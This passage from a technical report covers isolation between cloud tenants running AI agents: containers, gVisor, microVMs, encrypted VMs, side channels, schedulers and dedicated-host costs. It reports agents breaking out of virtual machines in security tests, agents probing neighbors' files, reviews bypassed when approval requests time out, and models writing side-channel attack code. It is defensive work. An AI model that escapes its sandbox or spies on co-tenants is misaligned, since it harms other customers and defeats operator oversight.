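Removing the limit still doesn't make answers completely independent of the batch. Computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Serving software may add numbers in a different order when the batch is larger, and the tiny difference occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. This makes an agent's behavior harder to reproduce, but a neighbor has no obvious way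 to choose the outcome.

### Why delay matters to an agent

Programs that compete for the same hardware slow each other down, an effect called contention. For example, the program that Fu and colleagues used to infer an agent's approval rule also raised the agent's median request time by five seconds. Someone asking a chatbot one question might tolerate that delay, but it adds more than three minutes when an agent calls the model 40 times in a row.

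Delay can also change what an agent does, because the systems around it often have time limits. If the confirmation of a payment arrives too late, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and it may pay twice if it tries again. The payment service can prevent this by giving each order a unique number and refusing duplicates.

Approval systems have a similar weakness. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) warn about systems that carry out an action if nobody responds to the approval request in time. If the reviewer is a second agent and a neighbor slows it down past the deadline, the action goes ahead without review. Nguyen and colleagues recommend rejecting the action when the request times out. They used a language model to help compile their list of threats and did not measure how common such systems are, but the recommendation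 is still sensible.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it helps prevent | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Damage from isolated bit flips | Several flips close together, and crashes when it can't repair them | Some speed and memory |
| Quotas | One tenant overloading a shared service | Delay when many tenants are busy at once | Tenants can't always use spare capacity |
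| Reserved capacity | Delay caused by neighbors | Contention in parts outside the reservation | Equipment that is sometimes idle |
| Batch-independent computation | Other requests changing an answer | Delay and bit flips | Slower or less efficient processing |

An agent with strict deadlines needs reserved capacity, because quotas only limit each tenant's use, and a hundred tenants who each stay within their quotas can still overload a server. Providers also often set quotas in requests or tokens per minute, which are poor measures of how much a request slows everyone else.

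Neither control reliably stops Rowhammer. GPUHammer worked while the attacker took ordinary turns on the GPU, so a limit on GPU time might not have prevented it. A reservation helps only if it also separates the tenants' memory, as MIG does. A more lasting remedy would be memory that counts how often programs open each row and refreshes the neighboring rows before their bits flip. The standard for DDR5, a type of main memory, includes such a design, but a software update can't add it to existing GPUs.

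Removing the limit on each expert is the surest protection against the batch attack that Hayes and colleagues tested, though it wastes some computation and memory. Shuffling the order of requests or choosing a larger *C* also stopped their attack, but neither is guaranteed to work. For a particularly sensitive request, they suggest running the model twice with the batch in different orders and investigating any significant difference between the answers.

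## Containers, user-space kernels, microVMs and encrypted virtual machines

An agent that writes and runs its own code can try anything its environment allows, including searching for another tenant's files on the same host. Providers confine such code with ordinary containers, gVisor (a user-space kernel), microVMs or encrypted virtual machines. The choice determines how much software has to fail before one tenant's code can open another's data. The choice matters much less for timing leaks, because tenants may share a processor under all four.

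On their main agent services, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare give each session or sandbox its own virtual machine, while Google normally uses gVisor. On all four, the customer is at least partly responsible for keeping two clients out of the same sandbox.

### Ordinary containers

A program can calculate by itself, but to open a file, use the network or get more memory, it has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a program in an ordinary container makes them directly to the host's kernel, which all the other containers on that host also use. When the law firm's agent opens a contract, the kernel looks for the file in its container's view of the disk, which doesn't include other containers' files.

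Only the kernel keeps those files hidden. If a fault in the kernel lets a program take control, the program can read the files and memory of every container on the host. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends stronger isolation for any code an agent has generated.

A careless setting can have the same effect without any fault in the kernel. Some containers have permission to use part of the host's disk or act as its administrator, and an agent in one of them may be able to reach its neighbors. Operators can forbid such settings, remove the agent's administrator rights and make most of its files read-only. These measures limit what an attacker can use, but the containers still share a kernel.

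### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, places a second kernel between the agent's code and the host's. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, without the special powers of an operating system, so engineers call it a user-space kernel. It intercepts the agent's system calls and handles most of them itself. When it needs the host's help, it uses a much smaller set of calls.

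gVisor's kernel is itself a confined program. To reach a neighbor, an attacker who takes it over normally also needs to exploit a fault in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor can still use.

The extra kernel slows every operation that goes through it. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the use of gVisor for a healthcare company with nine agents in production. It reports that gVisor adds about 2 to 5 milliseconds each time an agent opens a network connection. The model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, so the added delay is at most about 1% of that time. Sequential file reads have a larger overhead, about 20% to 40%, but those agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. An agent that compiles software or searches thousands of contracts on its own disk would be slowed more.

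Maiti calls the gVisor setup the company's target architecture, so the figures shouldn't be read as averages from long production use.

### MicroVMs

A microVM gives the agent its own complete kernel, and the processor enforces the boundary around it. The processor puts every memory address the guest kernel uses through a second translation, using a table that the hypervisor controls and the guest can't change. The table maps only to memory that belongs to that virtual machine, so an agent that takes over its guest kernel has full control of its own virtual machine but still can't access another's memory.

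The virtual machine also needs a disk and usually a network connection, and software on the host has to imitate these devices. An agent can get out only if the hypervisor or this device software fails. A conventional virtual machine can have dozens of imitated devices, many of which an agent never uses. Firecracker, the microVM software that Amazon developed for its serverless services, has only a few. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) chose Firecracker for an agent sandbox, judging it the strongest isolation that starts quickly enough to give every job its own virtual machine.

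Kata Containers offers similar protection to companies whose software is already in containers. It runs each pod, a small group of containers that run together, in a lightweight virtual machine. Kata works with several hypervisors, including Firecracker and the much larger QEMU, so a customer needs to know which one is in use to judge how much device software an agent can reach. The difference can matter, since VMScape extracted the disk key from QEMU's memory.

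Isolation also depends on how the microVM is set up. Firecracker comes with a program called the jailer, which limits the damage to the host if an agent takes over the device software. The first version of Ghosh's system ran Firecracker without the jailer.

InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that capable agents broke out of virtual machines in security tests that year. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), Schneier concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface, meaning code that an attacker can reach and search for faults. Providers can reduce the attack surface by leaving out every device and feature the agent doesn't need. They also have to install security fixes quickly, because a capable agent may find and use a known fault sooner than a human attacker would. A microVM makes both tasks easier, but its remaining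 code can still have faults.

### Start-up times

Operators are tempted to reuse old sandboxes when new ones take long to set up. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists approximate start-up times of 300 milliseconds for Docker containers that run without administrator rights, 200 for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker. Ghosh cites earlier work that puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

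These figures don't show that stronger boundaries are faster in general. Wang and Zheng developed a competing tool, which starts in about 6 milliseconds. Docker probably spends much of its startup time preparing files and networks. Daytona, which sells agent sandboxes, claims to create Docker containers in less than 90 milliseconds, according to InfoQ (2026). The provider's preparation seems to affect startup time at least as much as its choice of boundary.

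| Boundary | What must fail before code can open a neighbor's data | Software still shared | Reported costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, or a setting that restricts the container | The whole host kernel | About 300 ms to start |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then usually the host's | A small part of the host kernel | About 200 ms to start; slower file reads and new connections |
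| MicroVM | The hypervisor or the device software | The hypervisor and the host kernel beneath it | About 100 ms to start, or somewhat more |

Any of these delays would barely slow an agent that uses one sandbox for an entire task. But if the agent started a new sandbox for each of 40 short commands, startup would add a total of 4 seconds with Firecracker and 12 with Docker, based on the list's figures.

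Providers can hide most of the delay by starting sandboxes before anyone asks for them. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that Google's service can hand out 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster (a group of servers managed as one system), 90% of them within 200 milliseconds. Suspended virtual machines help refill the pool of ready sandboxes at lower cost. A sandbox started in advance is as safe as one started on request, provided no earlier client has used it.

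### What the main platforms use

Amazon's AgentCore runs each session in its own microVM unless the customer chooses the newer Instances option, where several agents can share a server. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that containers and processes on a shared server don't separate the agents securely, so all of them must trust each other. The legal software company could use this option for a team of agents working for one client, but agents working for different clients would need separate sessions.

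Google's Agent Sandbox runs on clusters that the customer sets up with Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many servers. It isolates code with gVisor and can use Kata instead, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*. Podala Narasimha reports that Microsoft's Kubernetes service includes a ready-made version of Kata, but that Amazon's had no managed equivalent in late 2026, so customers had to install gVisor or Kata themselves and keep it patched.

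Microsoft's Foundry service hosts complete agents, and Microsoft (2026) states that each session has its own sandbox, isolated by a hypervisor. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub Copilot's cloud sandboxes run on the same infrastructure. Azure also has a separate product, dynamic sessions, for running pieces of code. Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions overview* states that each of these sessions also has its own sandbox, based on the Hyper-V hypervisor.

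Cloudflare runs each of its Sandboxes in a separate virtual machine, according to its *Security model*. It also sells a lighter option, Dynamic Workers, which start in a few milliseconds and use a few megabytes of memory, according to the company's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*. Dynamic Workers rely on V8 to separate programs, as ordinary Workers do. A customer who chooses them for speed gives up the separate kernel and depends on the defenses Cloudflare has built around V8.

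### What remains after a session

Shutting down a virtual machine clears its memory, but an agent often needs its files again the next day. So most of these platforms can save files separately and attach them to a new machine.

| Service | When the machine stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore microVM | After 15 idle minutes or 8 hours, by default | Files, if the customer has added session storage |
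| AgentCore Instances | When the session stops | The session's disks, until the customer deletes the session |
| Google Agent Sandbox | When the operator pauses or removes it | Persistent storage and snapshots |
| Azure Foundry | After 15 idle minutes | The session's files, for up to 30 days |
| Azure dynamic sessions | After a set idle period of 5 to 60 minutes, by default | Nothing in the sandbox, which Azure deletes |
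| Cloudflare Sandboxes | After 10 idle minutes, by default in June 2026 | Files in a snapshot, if the customer has saved one |

AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* explains that a stopped session can continue in a new microVM when its next request arrives. A session identifier can therefore outlast many microVMs, and anyone who can use it may gain access to files from weeks ago. According to Google Cloud, a request for a sandbox on its service can return an existing one. An operator with several clients has to make sure an existing sandbox goes only to the client who used it before.

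The platforms also differ in how they decide who may return to a session. On Foundry, an isolation key determines which sessions a caller can see. By default, Microsoft derives the key from the caller's verified identity. If the legal software company made every request under one identity, all its clients' sessions would have the same key. The company can instead send a different key for each client, but Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* warns that the platform doesn't check whether the key is the right one for that client.

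AWS recommends that customers with high security needs call AgentCore under a separate identity for each user or group of users, so that AWS access rules can keep them apart. Cloudflare finds a sandbox by its name and advises customers to derive the name from the user's verified identity. If two clients get the same name, the second can open the first one's files.

### What the boundary doesn't protect

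Code inside a sandbox can normally use everything the customer has put there. AWS warns that any program in an AgentCore microVM can obtain the credentials that Amazon issues to the agent. The service's persistent storage records file permissions but doesn't enforce them. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* calls the sandbox the smallest unit of trust because users who share one can read each other's work. It gives the example of a programming tool that writes an access token into a settings file. A snapshot of the sandbox saves the token, and restoring the snapshot brings it back.

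Maiti found 12 keys for outside services in one agent's settings file. The remedy, as in the LeakLess design for Cloudflare Workers, was to move the keys to a separate program. Ghosh's system keeps them on the host and gives the virtual machine only placeholders. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't copy the real keys, but can still have the separate program use them. That program therefore has to restrict which services the agent can contact and, where possible, which actions it can request.

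### Encrypted virtual machines

gVisor and ordinary microVMs protect the provider's host from the agent, but don't protect the agent from the host. The software that runs a virtual machine can normally read all of its memory, so a dishonest administrator, or an intruder with the same access, could read the law firm's contract.

An encrypted virtual machine, usually sold as a confidential virtual machine, is designed to stop the host's software from reading its memory. The processor encrypts that memory with a key the host can't obtain, and decrypts the data only for use inside the processor. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, two widely used versions, also try to stop the host from secretly changing the memory.

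Before sending any secrets, the customer can check which software the machine started with. The processor produces a signed report identifying that software, and the customer compares it with the expected version. This process is called attestation. The operator can read the contract only if the processor's protection or its signing system fails, or if the software inside the machine leaks the contract.

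Encryption can also help against other tenants. If a neighbor broke out of its own virtual machine and took over the host, the law firm's memory would still be encrypted. But the provider still needs a secure hypervisor to stop the neighbor from interrupting or shutting down the firm's work.

Memory encryption adds work for agents that move a lot of data. The host can't read the encrypted memory, so the virtual machine generally has to copy data into an unprotected area before the host can send it to a disk or network. Software inside the machine must encrypt anything confidential before copying it there. If the model runs elsewhere, prompts also have to leave the machine, so the model server and its GPU need their own protection.

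### Why timing leaks remain

All these boundaries control what a program may access or change. A program that times a shared cache accesses only its own memory, so it breaks no rule that gVisor or a hypervisor could enforce. The leaks between virtual machines on Google's cloud show that separate kernels don't stop leaks through shared hardware. Wang and Zheng state that their sandbox doesn't cover side channels.

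Memory encryption doesn't prevent leaks through the processor's cache either. Suppose a program reads one part of its memory if a company is on a confidential list of merger targets, and another part if it isn't. Encryption hides the contents of both parts, but whichever part the program reads still takes up space in the cache. A neighbor who can measure the cache may be able to tell which part the program read without decrypting anything. A dishonest operator may get an even clearer signal, because the operator controls when the virtual machine runs and what runs beside it.

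Stronger boundaries remove some timing signals. Two virtual machines normally have separate copies of their software in memory, so neither can time its access to a shared copy unless the provider merges identical copies to save space. Running them on separate cores also helps, but they usually still share the larger cache and the path to main memory.

An agent can't easily hide its pattern of memory use the way good encryption software does, because it may open a different file or run a different program depending on what it has just read. To stop the remaining leaks, the provider has to divide the hardware itself, as MIG partly does for GPUs, or keep tenants who don't trust each other on separate hosts.

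## Placement policies and what they cost

A provider can reduce co-residency without new hardware by changing its scheduling rule. In one simulation, a rule that keeps each tenant on hosts it already uses made attackers three to nine times less likely to reach their victim's host and reduced speed very little. Only a dedicated host keeps every other customer off the machine. In a published price example, a dedicated host cost 13 to 19 times as much as a serverless platform, but the gap shrinks quickly if one principal runs several agents on the host.

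| Policy | Where the scheduler puts new work | Who can end up beside a tenant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | Any host with room | Anyone | Many cold starts |
| Placement for speed | A host that already has the program or its files | Anyone whose programs the rule sends to the same hosts | Little, but outsiders can learn the pattern |
| Tenant reuse | A host that already serves the tenant, if it has room | A few others, more when hosts are scarce | Slightly fewer warm starts and probably more machines running |
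| Separate pools | A host reserved for the tenant's trust domain | Nobody outside the trust domain | Spare capacity in every pool |
| Dedicated hosts | A host that one customer rents whole | Only that customer's own work | Payment for idle time |

### Why random placement does poorly

If a scheduler sends every request to a random host, it scatters the victim's work as well as the attacker's. For *N* hosts, *a* requests from the attacker and *b* from the victim, Shao and colleagues calculate that the expected number of hosts on which both have run is

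*N* × [1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*a*] × [1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*b*]

The first bracket is the chance that the attacker has reached a given host, and the second is the chance that the victim has. With 1,000 hosts, the expected number of shared hosts is about 9 if each side makes 100 requests and about 400 if each makes 1,000. The two sides would share fewer hosts at any one moment, because idle instances shut down after a while.

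A scheduler that reuses running instances keeps a small program on one host however many requests it gets, so *b* stays at 1. Even an attacker with 100 separate programs placed at random would have only about a 10% chance of sharing the victim's host.

Random placement looks better for rented virtual machines, where Varadarajan and colleagues used it as their standard, than for serverless platforms. An attacker renting virtual machines gets one random placement for each machine it starts and pays for, while on a serverless platform every cheap request can get a new placement.

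Shao and colleagues suggest adding a little randomness to a scheduler that otherwise reuses hosts, so that outsiders can't easily predict its choices. They did not test how much would be enough.

### The Double-Dip rule

Double-Dip, the scheduler that Shao and colleagues designed as a defense, follows two steps when a tenant's function needs a host:

1. If a host already serves that tenant and has enough free resources, the function runs there.
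2. Otherwise, the function goes to the host that serves the fewest different tenants, among those with enough free resources.

Suppose the law firm's usual host is full, and three others have room. One has no tenants, one has two and one has five. The firm's next function goes to the empty host, and later ones can go there too.

The researchers compared Double-Dip with Helper, a scheduler modeled on Google's Cloud Run, on 100 simulated hosts. Each attacker account made ten attempts to share a host with one victim function, and each result is an average of 1,000 runs. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated chance of success if each account received one of the 100 hosts at random.

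| Attacker accounts | Success with Helper | Success with Double-Dip | One random host per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.495 | 0.056 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.781 | 0.118 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.203 | 0.182 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.306 | 0.395 |

The last two columns are close, which suggests that Double-Dip works mainly by sending an account's later attempts back to the host it already occupies, where they are useless. The attacker then has to open more accounts to make progress, so the provider's checks on new customers, such as asking for a verified payment card, become part of the defense.

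Double-Dip lost few warm starts. On a test cluster of 50 machines, it reused warm instances slightly less often than Helper and more often than OpenWhisk. With 50 users and 5,000 requests, it was only 0.39% behind Helper. However, a start counted as warm if the machine had ever run that function before. With enough requests, nearly every machine has run every function, so all schedulers score about the same.

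They also didn't measure how many machines the provider would have to keep running. Step 2 always selects an empty host when one is available, while a provider trying to save money would fill one machine before starting another.

Shao and colleagues offer a proof that Double-Dip minimizes the total overlap between tenants, but it shows only that each choice is the best one at the time. Suppose two hosts can each run two functions, and tenants A and B have one function on each. Tenant C arrives, and Double-Dip allows either host. If C joins B, B's next function has to go to A's host, and two pairs of tenants share a host. If C had joined A, only one pair would.

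A bigger problem for a company that serves many clients is that the rule treats an account as one tenant. Double-Dip would put the work of the legal software company's two hundred clients together wherever there was room. To separate them, the scheduler would have to apply the rule to trust domains instead of accounts, and the company would have to tell the provider which work belongs to which client.

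Reusing hosts is an older idea. *Secure Resource Management in Cloud Computing* (2025), a survey, describes one scheduler that returns customers to servers they have used before, and another that considers which customers have shared a server in the past. A stricter policy is to give groups of tenants separate pools of hosts. Shao and colleagues argue that this shouldn't slow customers down, because a function on Azure spread to at most four servers even at about 100 requests per second. That may be right for the customer, but the provider would still need spare machines in each pool. If two groups of tenants each need ten hosts at their peak, but never peak together, one shared pool might need only twelve hosts, while separate pools would need twenty in total.

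### Co-residency and overload in Kumo

In Kumo, a simulator that Shao and colleagues published in March 2026, the choice of scheduler changed co-residency by orders of magnitude, and the Double-Dip scheduler prevented co-residency in all 20 runs. Spare capacity probably helped, because 512 servers for 201 tenants let most tenants have servers to themselves. On a platform with more tenants than servers, some tenants would have to share under any scheduler.

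It is also somewhat unclear which version of Double-Dip the simulator ran. The Kumo paper describes Double-Dip as avoiding servers that recently hosted the same tenant, which is the reverse of step 1. Shao and colleagues give the original version in their conference slides. In Kumo, Double-Dip had about as few cold starts as the schedulers that reuse instances, which fits the original rule better. Random placement had far more cold starts, so it was slower than Double-Dip as well as less secure.

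Shao and colleagues also used Kumo to study denial of service, in which an attacker floods the platform with ordinary requests. They conclude that the scheduler matters much less here, because queue length and the number of servers determine the outcome once the platform is nearly full.

Their results support this only in part. They raised the attacker's traffic to as many as ten requests for each one from the victim. With Helper, the platform dropped noticeably more of the victim's requests as the attack grew. With Double-Dip, it dropped none, and the victim's slowest replies took hardly any longer. Random placement fell in between. The tests of queue length and cluster size all used Helper, so another scheduler might have given different results.

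Those tests do show that placement alone is not enough to keep agents running under heavy load. Longer queues meant fewer dropped requests but longer waits. Increasing the cluster from 128 to 2,048 servers reduced both dropped requests and waits, though each addition helped less than the one before.

### Moving tenants periodically

Reusing hosts tends to keep an attacker and a victim together once they share a host, which helps the attacker because many attacks take hours. In *Nomad*, Moon, Sekar and Reiter (2015) proposed that providers move virtual machines between hosts at regular intervals so that no two customers share a host for long.

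One proposed defense addresses an attack that took six hours to extract a 457-bit key. The provider would move virtual machines every 30 minutes and limit how long any two customers share hardware over the latest ten intervals, or five hours. Even an attacker that stayed beside the victim for all five hours couldn't extract the whole key. The customer also has to replace the key regularly, because an attacker could otherwise combine what it learned over several days.

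The choice of destination host matters as much as moving the virtual machine. In a simulation with 20 hosts, random moves allowed substantially more leakage than Nomad, which keeps a record of who has already shared a host with whom. Each move took about 1 to 1.5 seconds, and tests with a website and a data-sorting program showed little slowdown.

In *Catch Me if You Can*, Atya, Qian and colleagues (2019) tested customer-controlled moves of virtual machines between hosts. On their own private cloud, an attacker shared a host with the victim for about 1% of the time, or 14 minutes a day. Each virtual machine was unavailable for a few seconds a day. They also found that very frequent moves could reduce security, because the victim may return to a host where the attacker has stayed.

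There is reasonably good evidence that this defense works against slow attacks on long-running virtual machines. The L1TF Reloaded attack on Google's cloud took 14 hours on average, mostly to search the host's memory, and a move would probably have forced the attacker to start again. But Moon and colleagues acknowledge that Nomad in its normal setting can't stop an attack that takes two or three minutes. Nomad also assumes that attackers don't combine several accounts, though combining them is how attackers made progress against Double-Dip.

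Moving adds less for agents that get a new microVM for every session, because they already change machines fairly often.

### The price of a dedicated host

Shao and colleagues compared the monthly price of a small serverless workload with that of the cheapest dedicated host from the same provider, using prices from late 2025.

| Provider | Serverless | Dedicated host | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $17.18 | $323.28 | About 19 |
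| Azure | $33.30 | $444.03 | About 13 |

The workload was 30 million requests a year, a number taken from Coca-Cola's vending machine service. Each request used one processor core for 0.2 seconds, with 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of storage. The AWS host cost $0.449 an hour for 720 hours. The Azure price is for a type of machine that was due to retire on June 30, 2026, according to Azure Beginner to Hero's *Retirement* (2025). Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Azure's dedicated host service was continuing in August 2026 with no planned changes.

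These assumptions explain most of the difference. The workload is 2.5 million requests a month, or 500,000 seconds of work for one core. A 720-hour month has 2,592,000 seconds, so the work keeps about a fifth of one core busy. The AWS host can hold 16 small single-core virtual machines, so the customer uses about 1% of the host but pays for all of it.

The sum changes when one principal runs many agents, because AWS charges the same for a dedicated host however many virtual machines the customer puts on it, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Host pricing and billing* (2025). If each agent does as much work as the whole workload above, the monthly prices are:

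| Agents | Serverless | One dedicated host | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17.18 | $323.28 | 18.8 |
| 5 | $85.90 | $323.28 | 3.8 |
| 10 | $171.80 | $323.28 | 1.9 |
| 19 | $326.42 | $323.28 | 1.0 |

At 19 agents the two cost about the same, and the host is still only 23% busy on average. A customer who commits in advance may break even with fewer agents. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts pricing* lists savings of up to 72%. If the full discount applied, this host would cost about $91 and six agents would be enough to break even.

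Averages make the dedicated host look better than it may be in practice. A serverless platform adds instances when many requests arrive at once, but the dedicated host can't run more than 16 of the small virtual machines. This limit matters more for agents, because a session may last for minutes and hold its memory while it waits for the model. A customer who can't tolerate an outage also needs a second host, which moves the break-even point to 38 agents.

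AWS also sells Dedicated Instances, virtual machines on hardware that no other customer uses. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2*, they carry a fee of $2 an hour for each region, regardless of how many instances are running. That is $1,440 a month per region before any charge for the virtual machines, so the option suits customers with large fleets.

A company can spread the price of a dedicated host over all its agents, but agents should share a host only if they belong to the same trust domain. If the legal software company put all its clients' agents on one dedicated host, it would keep outsiders off that host, but agents working for rival law firms would still share it.

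### A platform with three principals

Tenants on dedicated hosts are still connected through the control plane, the software that manages a cluster. In Kubernetes, this includes the scheduler, the server that accepts commands, and a database of settings and passwords. In the talk *If it's shared, it's vulnerable*, NVIDIA engineer Kaiser (2026) warns that one leaked control-plane credential can expose every tenant's cluster. Kaiser recommends giving each tenant its own hosts and control plane, and sees no option between sharing a machine and not sharing it.

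That is the safest arrangement, but it is too strict to require of everyone. A platform might run ten agents each for a hospital, a furniture shop and a publisher of travel guides. The hospital's agents read patient records, while the others work mostly with catalogs and published text. Neither the shop nor the publisher would suffer much if a neighbor learned how busy its agents were.

| What they might share | Hospital | Furniture shop and publisher |
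|---|---|---|
| Host | Only among agents that may see the same records | With each other, in separate microVMs |
| GPU | With nobody else, in a server with no other tenants | With each other, through separate MIG instances or a model server with separate cache salts |
| Control plane | With nobody else | With each other, under separate credentials |

The hospital needs protection at all three layers. If it had its own host but sent prompts to the common model server, the records in those prompts would be on shared equipment. A separate GPU in a shared server would leave some risk, because Song and colleagues could estimate the length of a neighbor's answers through the server's main memory. The hospital's billing and treatment agents may also need separate hosts if the billing staff aren't allowed to read medical notes.

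For the shop and the publisher, tenant reuse is a sensible default. The scheduler would normally keep them apart and let them share a host when space ran short. The hospital needs a rule that never lets it share a host. If its host fails or fills up, its work has to wait for another of its own hosts, even if the shared pool has room. The scheduler also has to keep the other two tenants' work off the hospital's host, even when that host is idle.

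At the AWS prices above, and with the same workload for every agent, running all thirty on the serverless platform would cost $515.40 a month. Moving only the hospital to a dedicated host would raise the total 29%, to $666.88. Giving each principal a dedicated host would cost $969.84, 88% more than the serverless total. A spare host for the hospital would add $323.28 to either of the last two totals. These sums leave out the extra control planes and the hospital's GPU, which would probably cost much more than its host.

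## How realistic these attacks are when the tenants are agents

Side-channel attacks between tenants work on commercial clouds, but the research papers on them report agents carrying them out only in experiments. Stolen credentials and ordinary software faults are usually easier to exploit, so most attackers have little reason to use a side channel. Agents make these attacks somewhat more realistic because they can do part of the expert work, and an attacker who hijacks one can attack from its host without opening an account.

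### The case for doubt

In 2009, researchers managed to reach their targets' hosts on Amazon's cloud, although they had just started the targets themselves. ITPro's *Cryptography attack*, a later column about a laboratory attack that took a key from a neighboring virtual machine, still called it something of a mystery how an attacker could reach the right host outside a lab.

VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind L1TF Reloaded, lists other common objections to these attacks: they require expert knowledge of processors, and they leak data slowly and with errors.

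Cloud providers have also removed much of the sharing. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, two customers' virtual machines never use the same processor core at the same time. Most types keep their cores for as long as they run. Cheaper "burstable" types may take turns on a core, and AWS clears the traces between turns. AWS argues that this design rules out most processor attacks to date because they needed a shared core.

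That is a strong argument against those attacks, but virtual machines of some sizes still share part of the processor's larger cache. On a typical Intel server with two processors, a customer has to rent half the machine to avoid sharing one of those caches.

An attacker also has easier options. L1TF Reloaded took 15 hours on average to extract a key under noisy conditions, while the bug in Asana's tool server could show one customer's data to another without any attack. Pirch and colleagues found at least one serious weakness in each of the four agents they tested, such as access to other users' session logs. An attacker who can open those logs doesn't need to infer their contents from timing. Using a stolen password is even easier, because it works from anywhere and its use can look normal.

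The lack of known victims fits this view. Schwarzl and Pedersen report that Cloudflare found no sign of anyone exploiting its weakness over three years.

### Why the doubts have weakened

Researchers have since overcome each technical objection in at least one real setting. Zhao and colleagues leaked information between tenants on Google's Cloud Run despite the noise of a live service. Attacks on Cloudflare Workers have become hundreds of times faster.

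L1TF Reloaded also weakens the objection about finding a target. Hertogh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing in advance about the other customers on the host. Their attack revealed the virtual machines there and the programs they were running, then located the web server's key. An attacker who would accept any valuable key can therefore start with whoever happens to be on the host, but the objection still holds for a rival who wants one particular law firm's contract.

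The lack of known victims is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because Google, Amazon and Cloudflare all failed to detect the researchers' attacks on their systems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an attack has taken place. If the provider's monitoring would catch nine attacks in ten, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would catch only one in ten, the chance is still about 9%. Cloudflare found nothing in three years, but its monitoring was probably closer to the second case, at least for attacks like the one its detector missed.

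None of this shows that criminals use side channels. Specialists developed these attacks, and the providers have since fixed or reduced the weaknesses that the attacks exploited. An attacker will normally try an exposed password first. Side channels are worth the effort mainly against a valuable target that has blocked easier attacks.

### What agents change

An unfamiliar program is a warning sign on an ordinary web server, but it is routine for a provider that hosts agents, because agents write and run new code as part of their job.

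Agents are also attractive targets. Many hold credentials for several services, so an attacker who learns a few hundred bits may gain access to an account containing thousands of documents.

An agent that runs for a long time gives a slow attack more time to work, although the platform limits how long the agent stays in one microVM. By default, Amazon's AgentCore stops a microVM after at most eight hours, which is less time than L1TF Reloaded needed on average. The limit helps less if the agent uses the same password in its next session.

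Repetition helps an attacker who has to compare a victim's activity with earlier recordings. Fu and colleagues inferred an agent's approval rule by relying on repeated requests and advance knowledge of the tasks. An attacker could more plausibly have such knowledge about an agent than about a person's conversations with a chatbot, because many agents repeat a published workflow. This predictability also makes an agent's standard instructions easy to find in a shared prompt cache.

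### Agents with malicious owners

Someone can use an agent to attack a neighboring tenant. Two studies from May 2026 give some idea of how much of such an attack a language model can carry out.

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) had three models write test programs for two well-known processor attacks. Without help, the models produced a complete working program in at most 20% of attempts. The researchers then gave them tools to measure the hardware, a second agent to check the results, and written guidance on their typical mistakes. The success rate on an AMD processor rose to 60–90%, depending on the model and the attack. Each program took about four to seven minutes and cost between $1.15 and $3.01.

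These tests were much easier than attacking another tenant. In one, the program had to recover at least half of a secret the researchers supplied, and in the other it only had to detect a small timing difference. Everything ran on the researchers' own machines, and experts provided working examples and corrected some of the guidance. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones probably need less help.

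Dipta and colleagues expect malware developers to use language models for such attacks in the future. They argue that their system still helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can already test their own machines with it, while an attacker would need to do much more work to turn a test program into a real attack. That seems right for now, but the defenders' advantage will shrink if models become able to do that work too.

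*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCAgent, a system that automates the search for previously unreported leaks through which one iPhone app could tell what the user is doing in another. An agent first explores apps and picks out activities people might want to keep private. A language model then reads technical documentation and proposes signals that might reveal them. A checker rejects proposals that contradict the documentation, break the phone's rules or carry too little information. Finally, a classifier learns to recognize each activity from about 40 examples.

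SCAgent found 39 signals that earlier research on iPhones had not reported. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best earlier system.

| Method | Which of 100 apps was in use | Which of 100 websites was open |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| SCAgent, all signals | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| SCAgent, without signals known from earlier work | 95.0% | 90.1% |

The last row suggests that blocking a list of known leaks would not be enough. SCAgent could also distinguish private activities inside an app, such as recording a pregnancy, with more than 97% accuracy when it used all its signals. The model fees were low, at about $2 to explore each app and 22 cents for each batch of ten proposals.

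In the main run, the checker rejected 41 of the language model's 80 proposals. Thirty carried too little information, ten needed access that an ordinary background app doesn't have, and one repeated an earlier idea. People had to set up the phones and match activities found in Android apps to their iPhone versions.

The researchers told Apple about the signals in January 2026, and Apple was still examining them when they wrote the paper. On a recent version of iOS, SCAgent still identified websites 96.5% of the time. Adding enough noise to the readings cut its accuracy on websites to about 30% in the main tests, but would also make the readings less accurate for legitimate apps.

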